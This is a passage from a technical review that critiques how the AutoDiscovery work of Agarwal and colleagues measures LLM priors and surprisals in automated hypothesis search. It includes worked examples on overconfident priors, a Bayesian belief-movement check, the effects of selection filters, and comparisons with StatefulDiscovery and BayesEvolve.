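Bayes' rule supports using earlier results, since the posterior after one experiment becomes the prior for the next. *From Prompts to Posteriors* applies this rule to repeated experiments on a fixed set of hypotheses. AutoDiscovery tests a new hypothesis each time, so the model has to judge, for example, how far a finding about all hurricanes applies to severe ones. The prompt lists each earlier hypothesis with only a number for the belief after its test, and leaves out the test's output. If the model misread an earlier result, the mistake carries over into later priors.

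### Is a prior closer to the posterior a better prior?

Agarwal and colleagues judge each way of supplying earlier findings by how much it reduces the number of surprisals. This is reasonable because the model forms its updated prior before it sees the new test, so a prior close to the posterior means the model predicted the posterior well. A coherent prior also equals the expected posterior, which makes it the best guess available before the test, as measured by expected squared error.

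But counting surprisals differs from measuring squared error, and it can favour an overconfident prior. Suppose the posterior for a hypothesis will be 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. The coherent prior is then 0.58.

| Prior | Change if the posterior is 0.9 | Change if it is 0.1 | Chance of a surprisal | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.15 |
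| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 40% | 0.23 |

With the threshold of 0.3, the coherent prior always produces a surprisal, while the overconfident prior does so only 40% of the time. The count of surprisals therefore ranks the overconfident prior higher, but squared error ranks it lower. Agarwal and colleagues could also report the average squared change, since they already have the beliefs needed to compute it.

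An uninformative prior can also reduce the number of surprisals. If most posteriors are between 0.25 and 0.75, setting every prior to 0.5 eliminates most surprisals without using any knowledge of the subject. A low squared error would also mean little if the posteriors themselves were wrong.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. It compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, which should be equal on average for a Bayesian. For a yes/no question, the standard measure of movement is the squared change in probability, and the measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p). For example, a belief of 0.60 might have a 40% chance of rising to 0.90 and a 60% chance of falling to 0.40. The expected movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and falls to an average of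 0.18, also a drop of 0.06.

If beliefs move more than uncertainty falls, the model is overreacting to evidence or started with poor priors. The biochemical study estimated beliefs from models' reasoning and from the experiments they chose. It found no sign that the models failed to revise their priors, and its results suggest that the first round of data replaced most of their prior beliefs. The same check would work on AutoDiscovery's original priors, updated priors and posteriors, and could show whether earlier findings improve the priors or change them without improving them.

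### Changing the reward and changing the selection

Agarwal and colleagues tried to stop the search from pursuing repeated surprises by calculating the reward from the updated priors. This made almost no difference to the number of surprisals that remained after accounting for earlier findings.

This may be because the reward affects which branch the search extends, but the system then picks at random from the untested hypotheses it has already generated there. Agarwal and colleagues replaced that random choice with two rules. The first discards a hypothesis if earlier findings move its prior by more than 0.2, because the model can already partly predict the result. The second chooses the remaining hypothesis least similar to those already tested. They also began removing near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

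Together, these changes increased the yield by about 31%, or 41 surprisals per run of 500 hypotheses. About half of that gain came from removing duplicates, since the improvement was only about 21 surprisals, or 13%, when duplicates were also removed from the original search. Agarwal and colleagues took out each component in turn and found that removing duplicates mattered most, followed by the belief filter and then the similarity rule. Switching back to the original reward made little difference.

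This suggests that the belief measure is more useful for rejecting individual hypotheses than for choosing between branches. A good control would run the same search with random rewards. If that search found as many surprisals, the belief-based reward would not be helping to find them.

However, the filter can discard important hypotheses. Suppose the model starts with a belief of 0.5 in a hypothesis, and earlier findings lower it to 0.1. The filter discards the hypothesis because the model now expects it to fail. If the hypothesis were true, it would contradict the earlier findings and be one of the most important results of the run. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look in light of stronger or conflicting evidence.

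### How related systems form expectations

Other discovery systems use expectations to guide a search without counting yes/no answers. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) describe an agent that writes down the effect it expects before each analysis and compares it with the result. A large discrepancy can start a new line of investigation. They call this signal heuristic, but it takes little computation and is easy to inspect. The agent also keeps track of competing explanations and gaps in the evidence. On 40 tasks, it produced 23% more well-supported and valuable claims than the best of four alternatives, which included AutoDiscovery's code. Another language model judged the claims, so the comparison depends on a model's opinion, though not on a measure of its surprise.

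*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) applies a similar idea to the design of image-recognition models. Its system stores hypotheses about what makes a design work and uses them to decide which design to develop further and which uncertain mechanism to test next.

*BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu et al., 2026) turns experimental results into explicit beliefs about which candidates will do well, including how uncertain each belief is. On artificial optimisation problems, it found good solutions with fewer experiments than systems that relied on a record of past results. Its beliefs also predicted the quality of candidates it had not yet tried. AutoDiscovery's priors could be tested in the same way, by eliciting them for a random sample of hypotheses, running the experiments, and scoring the priors against the results instead of against the model's later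 beliefs.
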